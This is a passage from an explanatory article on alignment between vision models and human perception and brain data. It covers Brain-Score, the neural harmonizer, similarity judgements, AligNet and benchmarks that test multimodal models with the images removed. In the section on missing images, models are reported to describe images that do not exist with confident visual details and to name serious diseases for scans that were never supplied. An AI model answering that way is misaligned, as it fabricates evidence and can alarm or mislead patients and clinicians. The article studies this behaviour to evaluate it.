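Gradients are imperfect evidence of what a model uses. Suppose a model's score for "dog" is the larger of its evidence from the face and its evidence from the tail. If the face evidence is slightly larger, the gradient is zero across the tail, even though the model would still answer "dog" from the tail if the face were covered. Gradients also measure sensitivity to tiny changes, which adversarial training reduces. An adversarially trained network could therefore rank first partly because its gradients contain less of the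 faint, scattered detail that people ignore, even if it relies on much the same regions as other networks.

The human maps have a weakness too, because they record what players think a partner needs. Fel and colleagues checked them with a separate experiment, in which 199 people had 550 milliseconds to decide whether a picture showed an animal. Each picture showed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that Clicktionary players had marked as important, against noise. The team compared how people's and models' accuracy rose as more of these pixels appeared. More accurate models again matched people less well. This result doesn't depend on gradients, so it is the better evidence that people and models use different strategies.

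### Predicting neurons

The *inferotemporal cortex*, or IT, is a late stage of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects. To compare a network with it, researchers show a monkey a set of pictures and record how strongly each neuron fires. They run the same pictures through the network and record the activity of the units in one layer. For each neuron, they then find the weights w₁, w₂ and so on that make

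predicted response = w₁ × unit 1 + w₂ × unit 2 + …

as close as possible to the recorded responses. They test the weights on held-out pictures, which played no part in the fit, and correlate predictions with recordings. A neuron does not respond identically each time it sees a picture, so they divide by a noise ceiling. They repeat this for every layer and keep the best one.

The Brain-Score benchmark applies this procedure to many networks. It builds on work from 2013 and 2014 in which Daniel Yamins and colleagues showed that networks trained only to recognise objects predicted IT responses better than a network trained directly on the neural data. This suggested that the demands of recognition had shaped the visual cortex, and that engineers would produce better models of the brain just by building better classifiers.

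Linsley and colleagues report that the best fits to Brain-Score's IT recordings improved with networks' ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, where the networks explained roughly half of the variance in the neurons' responses. Above that accuracy, the fits got worse.

Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found the same decline across 135 networks, using recordings that also show which parts of a picture the neurons respond to. The monkeys kept their eyes on a point while each picture appeared in many positions, so that every part of it in turn fell where the neurons were sensitive. The best-fitting units of highly accurate networks often responded to the background, whereas the neurons responded to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces. The recordings may not be typical of IT as a whole,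 because they come from only two monkeys, who saw 14 pictures each, and from patches of IT that the researchers had located by their response to faces.

The 2025 survey extended the comparison to hundreds of networks, many of them as accurate as people. EVA-02, which was more accurate than people, predicted IT responses about as well as MobileNetV3, a network from 2019. Among the less accurate networks, those with higher accuracy and more training data tended to predict IT responses better. Among the more accurate ones, neither size, design nor the variety of training data explained why some predicted IT responses better than others.

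### Does the fit really get worse?

The reversal depends on which networks are in the sample. Public collections contain the networks that engineers chose to build, and the most accurate of these differ from older ones in size, training data and training method all at once. The published trend lines also follow the best-fitting networks at each level of accuracy, which favors levels with more networks because the best score tends to rise with the number of networks.

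Controlled experiments have not reproduced the fall. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), Gokce and Schrimpf trained over 600 networks from scratch under matched conditions. As the networks and their training sets grew, the fit to neurons levelled off, while agreement with people's choices in object recognition kept improving. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) found that the fit rose with accuracy even among highly accurate networks trained with labels, but by less and less. The relation was particularly strong in higher visual areas.

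These studies disagree on whether the fit to neurons falls, levels off or rises slowly as networks become more accurate, so they can't all be showing the effect of accuracy itself. The fall may come from something else that accurate public networks share, such as the web pictures many of them train on. All the studies agree that, past a certain accuracy, further gains improve the fit little or not at all.

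### Training on human maps

If accurate networks look at the wrong regions, developers can try to teach them the right ones. Fel and colleagues' *neural harmonizer* adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

total = classification error + λ₁ × difference between maps + λ₂ × size of the network's weights.

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each term counts. To calculate the difference between maps, the program rescales the model's gradient map and the human map to the same average and spread, and keeps only the regions that are more important than average. It then compares the maps at several levels of blur, so the difference is smaller when they highlight roughly the same regions, even if the details differ.

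Four networks trained this way, including a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, were more accurate and better aligned with the human maps than the same designs trained only to classify. The better alignment is unsurprising, because the harmonizer trains the same gradients that the test measures, though on different pictures. A network could learn to produce humanlike gradients without changing much else.

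The monkey recordings are a more independent check because they were not used in training. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues found that six harmonized networks predicted IT responses significantly better than the best of the 135 others in all three sets of recordings. Several of the six had standard designs, so such designs can fit IT well. Adversarial training and learning without labels, which some researchers consider closer to biology, had made no difference.

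### What a good fit can hide

A linear fit can give any weight to any feature, so it can predict a neuron's responses well while using features that have little to do with how the neuron works. Suppose a neuron responds only to feature A, whose standard deviation across natural pictures is 1. The fit gives A the correct weight of 1 but also gives a weight of 3 to an unrelated feature B, some fine detail whose standard deviation is only 0.05. Because B hardly varies, its wrong weight changes the predictions little, and they still correlate with the neuron's responses at 0.99.

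The mistake appears when researchers use the fit to design a picture that should make the neuron fire more. They change the features in proportion to their weights, so most of the change goes into B, which the neuron does not respond to. The neuron's response rises only about a third as much as it would if all of the change had gone into A. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, propose that this is why some networks predict neurons well but cannot control them. Fine details vary little in natural pictures, so the recordings barely constrain their weights.

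Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, had found such a case with two versions of ResNet-50, one standard and one adversarially trained, that predicted responses to natural pictures about equally well. They then used each network to alter ten photographs in 11 steps that should gradually lower or raise a neuron's firing, and showed the altered photographs to the monkey the next day.

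| Correlation between predicted and actual firing | First monkey | Second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

The adversarially trained network mostly changed the contours of faces, while the standard one changed local textures such as hair and fur. These averages cover only five recording sites per monkey, but the gap is large in both animals. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading models that had seemed equally good at prediction also differed on this test. The finding that adversarial training made no difference to the fit may therefore reflect the linear fit more than the networks.

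A high Brain-Score also doesn't guarantee humanlike perception of simpler things, such as textures. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) found no connection between convolutional networks' Brain-Scores and how well their encoding of textures matched human perception.

### Predicting the brain from texture

Texture may account for much of the fit between networks and brain responses. Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, recorded brain activity from 57 people with scalp electrodes (EEG). The participants saw 200 photographs, versions showing only the object, and versions that kept the textures but scrambled the contents until nothing was recognisable. Five networks processed the same images.

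When people looked at the original photographs, the networks' activity predicted the EEG almost as well when the networks received scrambled versions as when they received the originals. The match was closest when both networks and people received the scrambled versions. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) likewise attributes the networks' success at predicting brain responses to texture. It disputes the common view that this success shows networks and brains recognise objects by the same computations.

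Scalp electrodes pick up the combined activity of many neurons, so textures could dominate the signal even if smaller groups of neurons encode whole shapes. Loke and colleagues also used VGG-19 to make the scrambled versions, which therefore preserve the kind of information that convolutional networks compute. But the result fits earlier reports they cite that human visual cortex represents objects in a texture-like way. People still identify a cat with elephant skin by its shape, so if the visual cortex does encode objects largely by texture, a network can match it closely and still lack whatever lets people use shape.

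### Models that learn from several views

Most of the networks described so far learned from unrelated still pictures. People see the same scene from successive positions, with some sense of how far away things are and how they themselves have moved. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested networks trained on similar information. These networks receive several pictures of one scene and learn to predict where each camera stood, how far away each point is, and how reliable each distance prediction is.

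The test shows three pictures, two of the same object from different angles and one of a different object, and the observer has to find the odd one out. The objects include chairs, cars and nameless abstract shapes. More than 300 people completed about 25,000 trials. The team did not train the networks on the task. They ran each pair of pictures through a network. Two different objects have no matching points, so the team counted the picture whose pairs produced the least confident predictions as the network's answer.

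The network VGGT scored 83.0% and people scored 78.9%, on a scale where guessing scores 0% and perfect performance scores 100%. The difference was not statistically significant. DINOv2-Large, which learns from single pictures without labels, scored 28.5%.

VGGT also predicted which trials people found hard. The team sorted the trials into 30 groups by the network's confidence. People were right 63.0% of the time in the least confident group and 92.5% in the most confident, and confidence and human accuracy correlated at 0.83 across the groups. To predict reaction times, the team found the earliest of VGGT's 24 main layers where the correct answer could be read and stayed the same in later layers. People took about 3.2 seconds on trials that the network solved in early layers and up to 4.2 seconds on those it solved in late ones. Layer and reaction time correlated at 0.80 across groups.

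Averaging over groups removes most of the random variation between trials, so such correlations look stronger than they are across individual trials. With the network's confidence held constant, the layer still predicted reaction time, but the correlation was only 0.16, which explains under 3% of the variance. Bonnen and colleagues point out that people solve these problems with a series of eye movements, while VGGT processes each pair in one pass. The two may slow down on the same trials only because those trials are harder.

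### Training objective or scale?

VGGT's first stage is DINOv2-Large, so the rise from 28.5% to 83.0% comes from what follows that stage. Making DINOv2 bigger helped much less, and its largest version reached only about half of human accuracy. This is good evidence that more of the same training would be an inefficient way for a model to learn 3D shape, and that learning how views of a scene relate works better.

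VGGT and DINOv2 differ in more than their training objective. VGGT has extra layers, trains on different data with measured distances as a guide, and can examine two pictures together, while DINOv2 encodes each separately. The team also read out the models' answers differently, using confidence for VGGT and the similarity of the encodings for DINOv2. The objective is also not enough by itself to reach human accuracy, since three other multi-view networks, DUSt3R, MASt3R and Pi3, fell short of it.

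The harmonizer allows a cleaner comparison because it changes the training target while keeping the network design and images the same. It made networks rely on image regions closer to those people use and improved their fit to neural responses, which scaling alone had not done among the most accurate networks. But it trains networks to copy human data, so it does not explain how people come to rely on those regions. Nobody has reported whether its advantage holds in networks as large as today's leading ones.

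Other results suggest that the training objective is not the whole explanation. In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Hebart (2026) looked for properties that recur in how 162 models encode objects. Models with more of these common properties better predicted both monkey IT responses and people's similarity judgements, but neither objective, size, design, training data nor accuracy explained which properties became common.

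Even networks trained on video fail to reproduce at least one human illusion, the motion aftereffect, in which a stationary object seems to shift position after someone watches steady motion for a while. Kar (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks*, reports that the position encoded by monkey IT neurons shifts in the same way as people's reports, although the picture on the retina has not changed. Standard, recurrent and leading video networks all encoded the object's position accurately, but none produced the shift. When the researchers applied the changes they had measured in IT to the networks' features, similar shifts appeared. The networks lacked a way for recent experience to alter how they encode the next picture, and a benchmark that scores each picture separately would not detect that.

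## Similarity judgements and humanlike concepts

Besides naming chairs, a person who has the concept of a chair can judge that a stool is more like a chair than a lamp is, recognise a chair of an unfamiliar design, and still recognise a chair after someone has reupholstered it. For a model's concept of a chair to be humanlike, the model must represent chairs as close to the things people find similar to them, extend the category to the same new cases as people do, and ignore the same changes. Metamers test the last of these requirements. Similarity judgements test the first, and researchers have collected millions of them.

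### Finding the odd one out

In an *odd-one-out task*, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the other two, which implies that the other two are the most similar pair. This avoids the need for a rating scale, which people might interpret in different ways.

Researchers usually work out a vision model's choice from its representations. Suppose a model encodes each picture as just two numbers, one for green, rough surfaces and one for animals:

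| | Green and rough | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 2 | 1 |
| Cabbage | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 |

A common measure of similarity is the *dot product*, which multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds up the results. For the lizard and the cabbage it is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, for the lizard and the dog it is 1, and for the cabbage and the dog it is 0. The lizard and the cabbage are the closest pair, so the model's odd one out is the dog. Most people would probably pick the cabbage. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) found that a real model, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, placed lizards close to some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background.

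The similarities also give a probability for each pair:

probability of a pair = exp(its similarity) / sum of exp(similarity) over all three pairs.

In the example, lizard and cabbage have a 67% probability of being the closest pair, lizard and dog 24%, and cabbage and dog 9%.

A model's score is the share of human answers that its choices match. Guessing gives 33.3%, but no model can reach 100% because people disagree. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, contrast "cat, dog, candelabra", which has an obvious answer, with "knife, table, candelabra", which does not. For the largest collection of such judgements, researchers got 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets and estimated the best possible score, or noise ceiling, at 67.2%.

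People's similarity judgements also depend on the instructions. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, different groups judged the same 190 objects by their visible properties, by their use, or by where one would find them. A candelabra may go with a knife because both are metal, or with a table because both belong in a dining room. A model can therefore match people under one instruction but not under another.

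### Comparing two similarity matrices

Researchers can also record the similarity of every pair of pictures in a square table called a *similarity matrix*. They make one for people and one for the model. To fill in the human matrix, they ask people to rate pairs from 0 to 10, or to arrange pictures on a screen so that similar ones are close together. They correlate the matching entries of the two matrices, counting each pair once. This method is called *representational similarity analysis*. Many studies correlate ranks instead of raw values, so the two matrices need not use the same units.

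The lizard, cabbage and dog make three pairs. The model ranks lizard–cabbage as most similar, then lizard–dog, then cabbage–dog. If people rank the first two the other way round, the rank correlation is 0.5, although the model and people disagree about the odd one out. An early study of neural networks, *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, used the average judgements of 16 people on 92 objects, which make 4,186 pairs. The networks explained these judgements no better than models based on categories did.

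Both the correlation and the odd-one-out score measure *representational alignment*, the degree to which a model's representations of a set of images relate to one another in the same way people's do. Neither shows which properties of the images produced the agreement.

### The dimensions behind people's choices

In 2020, Martin Hebart and colleagues studied similarity judgements using 1.46 million odd-one-out answers from 5,301 online workers. The pictures showed 1,854 everyday objects from a collection called THINGS. These objects form more than a billion possible triplets, so the team could only sample them. From the answers, they computed a short list of numbers for each object, such that the dot products between these lists predicted people's choices. They required the numbers to be non-negative and mostly zero or close to it, so that a few properties describe each object.

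The resulting dimensions were mostly easy to name. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* describes a later version with 66 dimensions, derived from 4.7 million judgements. Some are perceptual, such as "red" and "round", and others are conceptual, such as "animal-related". A related method matches about 64% of people's answers, close to the ceiling of 67.2%.

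The dimensions are a good summary of what people's choices depend on, but they may not be separate parts of human thought. The rule against negative numbers makes the dimensions easier to interpret, but other rules could produce different dimensions that predict the same choices.

### Data and training objective matter more than size

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues used the THINGS judgements to test a wide range of networks. A network's ImageNet accuracy was almost unrelated to how well its choices matched people's (a correlation of 0.10). Neither its number of parameters nor its design made a consistent difference.

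The training objective, the quantity that training tries to minimise, did affect the scores. ResNet-50s trained with different objectives scored quite differently, while different designs trained with the same objective scored similarly. Among networks that learned without labels, the best matches came from two methods that teach a network both to group altered versions of one picture and to separate different pictures. Three methods that only group the versions did worse, despite higher ImageNet accuracy.

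The team then tested whether the information needed for humanlike choices was present but had the wrong weight. They learned a *linear transformation* from the judgements on some objects and tested it on others. Such a transformation re-weights and mixes the numbers in a representation. In the lizard example, doubling the "animal" column raises the dot product of lizard and dog from 1 to 4 and leaves that of lizard and cabbage at 2, so the cabbage becomes the odd one out with a probability of 87%.

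The transformation helped all kinds of networks and also improved their match with two sets of judgements from the arrangement task. Models trained on captioned pictures or on a very large labelled collection did best, at 60% to 61.5%. The captioned collections ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion pictures, yet the scores were nearly the same, so the researchers doubt that more pictures would close the remaining gap. Networks generally represented animals and food well but did worse on sports-related and royal objects, especially if they had trained only on ImageNet.

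*Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) studied how people generalise, using 86 representations to predict their choices as they learned from a series of pictures. All but one predicted the choices better than chance, and large models tended to do better. The results resembled those from only two of four sets of similarity judgements, and had a strong negative relationship with those from ClickMe, the game in which players mark the important parts of a picture. A model that generalises as people do may therefore be sensitive to quite different parts of a picture than people are, and calling a model "more aligned" means little without specifying which human behaviour it was compared with.

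### The same choice for different reasons

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) treated the network VGG-16 as a participant in the odd-one-out experiment. They used its representations of 24,102 pictures, 13 for each THINGS object, to generate 20 million choices. They then used the same method to extract 70 dimensions from these choices and 68 from the 4.7 million human ones.

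Two experts rated each dimension as visual, semantic (about what the object is or does), mixed or unclear, without knowing which dimensions came from the network. People's dimensions were mainly semantic, while many more of the network's were visual or mixed. Replacing the raters with a language model's encoding of the dimensions produced the same pattern. The dimensions from CLIP, which learns from captions, were less visual than VGG-16's but more visual than people's.

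The two similarity matrices correlated at 0.55, so each accounts for about 30% of the variation in the other. The best-matching pairs of dimensions correlated at up to 0.80, but even these could differ in meaning. The network had an "animal" dimension that gave low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh. Both people and the network had a dimension that seemed to stand for string, but the network's also included other objects, perhaps because they were thin and curvy.

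Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions one at a time and recalculated the choice probabilities to find out which dimensions decided each choice. People's choices depended mostly on semantic dimensions, and the network's on visual or mixed ones. In a sizeable share of triplets, people and the network chose the same picture based on different dimensions. Matching choices are therefore weak evidence that people and a network share concepts, and matching errors had the same weakness as evidence of a shared strategy.

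Part of the difference may come from the task, which gives people time to recognise the objects and think about what they know of them. Their judgements may therefore reflect their knowledge more than their perception. Mahner and colleagues accept that people, like the models, might rely mainly on visual properties when they first recognise an object.

### Humanlike dimensions without pictures

Language models have learned from much of what people write about objects, so they may do well on the semantic side of similarity. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements on the THINGS objects from language models, including *multimodal* ones, which also accept pictures. The judgements yielded 66 interpretable dimensions that grouped objects into humanlike categories.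 Xinhua (2025) reports that these dimensions correlated strongly with activity in parts of the human brain that respond to particular categories, and that multimodal models matched people's choices better than the other models.

The human data also yielded 66 dimensions, but this match means little, since Mahner and colleagues' method found 68 in the same human answers. More importantly, some of the models accept only text. They could not have received the pictures, so their humanlike dimensions must come from knowledge about the objects. A model can therefore score highly on this task without any vision.

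### Training a model on human judgements

If a linear transformation can bring a model closer to people, developers can also retrain the model itself. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes an earlier method that only transformed a finished network's representations, with an added term to preserve the similarities between close neighbours. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues went further with *AligNet*, which they published in *Nature* in 2025. Training a network directly on the THINGS judgements had made it worse at other tasks, so they used those judgements to build a "teacher" that could supply many more:

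1. They took a large SigLIP model, trained on captioned pictures, and learned a linear transformation that made its probabilities resemble people's. These included estimates of how uncertain people were about each triplet. The teacher's score on THINGS rose from 44.2% to 61.7%.
2. They sorted the ImageNet training pictures into groups by the teacher's representations, and drew 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one group and one from another.
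3. They trained other models, the "students", to reproduce the teacher's probabilities for each triplet.

Leaving out scaling constants, the student's training minimises

average over triplets of [ sum over the three pairs of p × ln(p / q) ] + λ × (change in the student's weights)²,

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair, q is the student's, and λ sets how strongly training holds the student to what it had already learned. Suppose the teacher gives the lizard and the dog 87% and the student gives them 24%, as in the earlier example. The sum for that triplet is then about 0.87, and it falls to zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

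To test the students, the team collected new judgements from 473 people. The triplets came from broadly different categories, from within one category, or from across a boundary, with two pictures from one category and one from another. The table gives the percentage of matching choices before and after the training:

| | THINGS | Different categories | Within a category | Category boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
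| ViT-B, trained with labels | 35 → 60 | 36 → 68 | 46 → 60 | 89 → 94 |
| DINOv2 | 51 → 62 | 57 → 69 | 58 → 62 | 90 → 93 |
| SigLIP, smaller version | 43 → 63 | 47 → 68 | 53 → 61 | 82 → 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, not retrained | – | 61 | 61 | 90 |
| People | 67 | 62 | 66 | 89 |

The last row gives the noise ceiling for THINGS. In the other columns, it shows how often one person agreed with the majority of four others. A model can exceed that figure because taking the majority answer removes many individual mistakes.

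The students also became unsure about the same triplets as people. Before the training, their uncertainty about broadly different objects barely correlated with people's response times. Afterwards, the correlation was roughly 0.4 to 0.5.

### What the retraining improved

The retrained models were usually better at learning new categories. With only one labelled example per category, their accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. They also did better when the training and test pictures showed different kinds of the same thing, such as Dalmatians in training and poodles in the test.

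Most of the gain in learning from few examples did not come from the human judgements. As a control, the team trained student models on the same SigLIP teacher without first fitting the teacher to human judgements. These students matched people's similarity judgements much less well but learned from a few examples almost as well. The human data still gave a small advantage in 80 of 110 comparisons.

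Training on human judgements had a clearer effect on which pictures the models treated as alike. The team picked 200 pairs of pictures on which the two versions of ViT-B disagreed strongly, and asked 49 people to rate how similar each pair was in content. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the version trained on human judgements and at −0.12 with the control. However, the team told people to ignore superficial visual features, so the experiment again tested knowledge of objects.

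In its announcement of the *Nature* paper, Google DeepMind (2025) said that the method improves robustness and is a step towards more trustworthy systems. The clearest improvement was on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that models tend to misclassify, where accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points on average. On noisy or blurred pictures and on artistic renditions, the average gain was under two points, and the SigLIP models got slightly worse. The retraining also barely changed how well the models' early layers predicted people's judgements of small distorted patches, which concern whether two images look alike rather than whether they show related things.

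None of these tests used adversarial perturbations, cue-conflict images or metamers, so they do not show whether a retrained model ignores the same changes that people do.

### Agreement that disappears on altered pictures

Two systems can agree perfectly about ordinary photographs and still disagree about altered ones. Suppose one system encodes only an object's shape (1 for an animal, −1 for a container) and the other encodes only its surface (1 for fur, −1 for anything smooth).

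| | Shape system | Surface system |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 |
| Teapot | −1 | −1 |
| Bottle | −1 | −1 |
| Dog with a china surface | 1 | −1 |
| Teapot covered in fur | −1 | 1 |

For the four ordinary pictures, the two similarity matrices are identical (correlation 1), so no odd-one-out test on these pictures could tell the systems apart. If we replace the dog and the teapot with the altered versions, the correlation falls to −0.5. Given the cat, the china dog and the furry teapot, the shape system picks the teapot as the odd one out and the surface system picks the dog.

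THINGS consists of natural photographs, in which shape, surface and category usually vary together. An alignment score from these photographs describes reasonably well how a model arranges them, but it can't show which of these properties the model relies on. The score is even less informative about small perturbations, because an attacker can change features that hardly vary between natural photographs and so have little effect on their similarities.

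### Does alignment predict robustness?

A model with humanlike representations might still turn out to be harder to fool. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, approached the question first with theory. They imagine a teacher who describes a new object to a learner through comparisons, such as "it is closer to a cat than to a chair". If the learner's representations reverse a share ε of these comparisons at random, each one carries

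1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of usable information. This is 0.53 bits when ε is 0.1 and zero when ε is 0.5. At 0.9 it is 0.53 again, because a learner who knows that most comparisons are reversed can turn them round. The theory thus predicts that learning from few examples is easiest with very high or very low alignment and hardest in between.

"Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning" compared 491 models with over 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. It found a roughly U-shaped relationship between alignment and performance, with the most and least aligned models doing better than those in between. By one measure of alignment, the five most aligned models averaged 59.9% on ImageNet-A, the five closest to average alignment 10.3%, and the five least aligned 30.9%. The paper's theory may not explain the good results of the least aligned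 models, because it predicts them only for models that reverse more than half of people's comparisons. A model can be the least aligned in a sample without doing that.

Comparing groups of only five of the 491 models also exaggerates the relationship. With ImageNet accuracy held constant, accuracy on ImageNet-A had a correlation of at most 0.24 with how far a model's alignment was from the average in either direction, which accounts for under 6% of the variance. The link between alignment and learning from few examples was also weaker for pictures of clothing than for ordinary photographs like those in the similarity judgements, and it was weaker still for handwritten digits.

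*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) tested 118 models on adversarial perturbations generated by AutoAttack and compared their accuracy under attack (robust accuracy) with their scores on 106 Brain-Score benchmarks. Some of these benchmarks measure how well a model predicts neural activity, some how closely its behaviour resembles people's, and some how well it performs on engineering tests such as distorted pictures. The average neural score explained at most 13% of the variance in robust accuracy. The average behavioural score explained 7%, and only under the weakest attack. Under the stronger attacks, models that scored as more humanlike on many of the behavioural benchmarks tended to be easier to fool.

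Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness much better than the averages did, including those measuring neural responses to textures in two early visual areas and how often a model follows shape in cue-conflict images. In their conclusion, Hoak and colleagues describe the best predictors as tests of a preference for texture over shape, but the cue-conflict benchmarks give higher scores for choosing shape. These benchmarks may predict robustness because adversarial training raises both robust accuracy and shape bias on cue-conflict images. With 106 benchmarks, a few strong correlations could also arise by chance. The attacks were also mild, since even the strongest changed pixel values by only a quarter of the usual limit for ImageNet.

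Neither Sucholutsky and Griffiths nor Hoak and colleagues tested whether a model's agreement with people's similarity judgements predicts its resistance to adversarial perturbations. The first study used similarity judgements without adversarial perturbations, and the second used adversarial perturbations but measured alignment in other ways.

In 2026, Reznik and colleagues tested the reverse question, whether robust models are more humanlike. They found that robust accuracy, size and ordinary accuracy did not significantly predict agreement with people across 17 adversarially trained classifiers. Among the four networks used to create the images, the least robust, a ResNet-101, agreed with people significantly more often than the most robust, a Swin-L, on images designed to make other networks disagree. However, all 17 classifiers came from near the top of a robustness leaderboard, and a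 sample with a wider range of robust accuracy might have revealed a relationship.

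## What multimodal chat models see

A multimodal chat model may answer a question about a picture correctly without relying much on the picture, because language models learn so much about objects from text.

### From picture to answer

Most multimodal chat models have three parts. An *image encoder*, often trained the same way as CLIP, divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A *projection*, a much smaller network, converts these lists into the form that the language model uses for pieces of text. The language model receives the converted patches along with the question and writes its answer piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation of everything so far. In LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open model, each list from the encoder has 1,152 numbers, and the projection reduces it to 896.

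The encoder usually finishes before the question has any influence, which is called *late fusion*, so it encodes a photograph of a puma the same way whether the question is about the animal's legs or its fur. Other models train on pictures and text together from the start.

A model shown this photograph and asked how many legs the animal has might answer "four" for any of three reasons. The image encoding might represent four legs. The model might identify a puma and rely on what it has learned about pumas from text. Or it might answer without using the picture, because four is the most common answer to such questions. All three produce the right answer on an ordinary photograph, but researchers can tell them apart by removing the picture or altering it so that the usual answer is wrong.

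### Answers without an image

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, removed the pictures and videos from six benchmarks and asked GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 the questions without mentioning that anything was missing. They report that the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. That share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

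Some of this is luck. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about medical scans. A model that gets 75% of them right with the scans would keep two-thirds of its accuracy by tossing a coin. For three multiple-choice benchmarks, the team also gives the number of questions that three of the models got right without images, which makes a correction possible. MMMU-Pro asks university-level questions, MedXpertQA-MM clinical ones, and MicroVQA questions about microscope images. The figures are percentages of right answers:

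| | Random guessing | Without images | With images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 25 | 47.9 | 76.0 |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 25 | 44.6 | 81.0 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 20 | 43.9 | 65.5 |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 20 | 37.9 | 77.8 |
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 20 | 43.8 | 61.5 |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 20 | 32.1 | 68.8 |

Without images, GPT-5.1 kept about half of its advantage over guessing, and Gemini 3 Pro kept between a quarter and a third. These shares are lower than 70–80%, but still large for tests of vision. MMMU-Pro was even designed to exclude questions that a text-only model could answer.

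Google's newer model, Gemini 3 Pro, seems to rely on images more than Gemini 2.5 Pro does. Images raised its accuracy on MMMU-Pro by 36 points, compared with 18 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the difference could come from Gemini 3 Pro declining to answer more often when there was no image.

A model can outscore experts on questions about images by using patterns in the questions alone. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading multimodal model, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Unlike the radiologists, the model had practised on over half a million questions from the same source, so the result is stronger evidence of a flaw in the benchmark than of medical skill in the model.

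Benchmark designers often look for such flaws by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This check finds too few of them. When GPT-5.1 was told to guess, it scored lower in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, and higher in only five, than when it was given the questions without their images and not told they were missing.

The models also described images that did not exist. The team wrote 200 questions about missing images, such as which type of fracture an X-ray showed. On average, the models answered more than 60% of them with visual details and no sign of doubt. When the team repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or made no diagnosis. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment, so a failed upload could produce an alarming diagnosis.

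To make the test fairer, Asadi and colleagues discarded every question that GPT-5.1 or either Gemini model had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of the questions. Many of the discarded questions may still have needed the image, because at least one of three models guessing independently among five options would be right on 49% of questions (1 − 0.8³). The remaining questions are also unusually hard, since their wording points to a wrong answer. This would explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the reduced MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing.

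The team acknowledges that high accuracy without images does not prove that a model ignores images when it has them. *Medical-Checklist* (2026) keeps the images and pairs each one with a correct caption and a copy in which one medical term has been replaced at random. The model must tell the correct caption from the altered one, although it might sometimes spot the wrong term because it does not fit the rest of the sentence.

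### A puma with five legs

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the legs of animals in pictures. They had an image generator draw well-known animals and add one leg to each, so that the usual answer would be wrong, then checked the pictures by hand. The final set had 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five.

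The models gave the right number of legs for every unaltered animal, but for only 2.1% of the altered ones. In 94% of cases they gave the animal's usual number. They also did badly on six other kinds of picture, including an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe, flags with a star missing and chessboards with an extra row. Their average accuracy across all seven kinds was 17%. GPT-5, released later in 2025, averaged 31%. It was right about 85% of the altered chess positions but only 5% of the altered animals.

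The models may make these errors because they favour what is usual, or because they are poor at counting and fall back on the usual number. Their perfect score on unaltered pictures does not rule out poor counting, because a model can recall that a puma has four legs without counting them. Two further experiments show that expectation plays a part. Removing the background, which makes the subject less recognisable, raised the average from 17% to 38%. Writing the subject's name above the picture lowered it to 13%.

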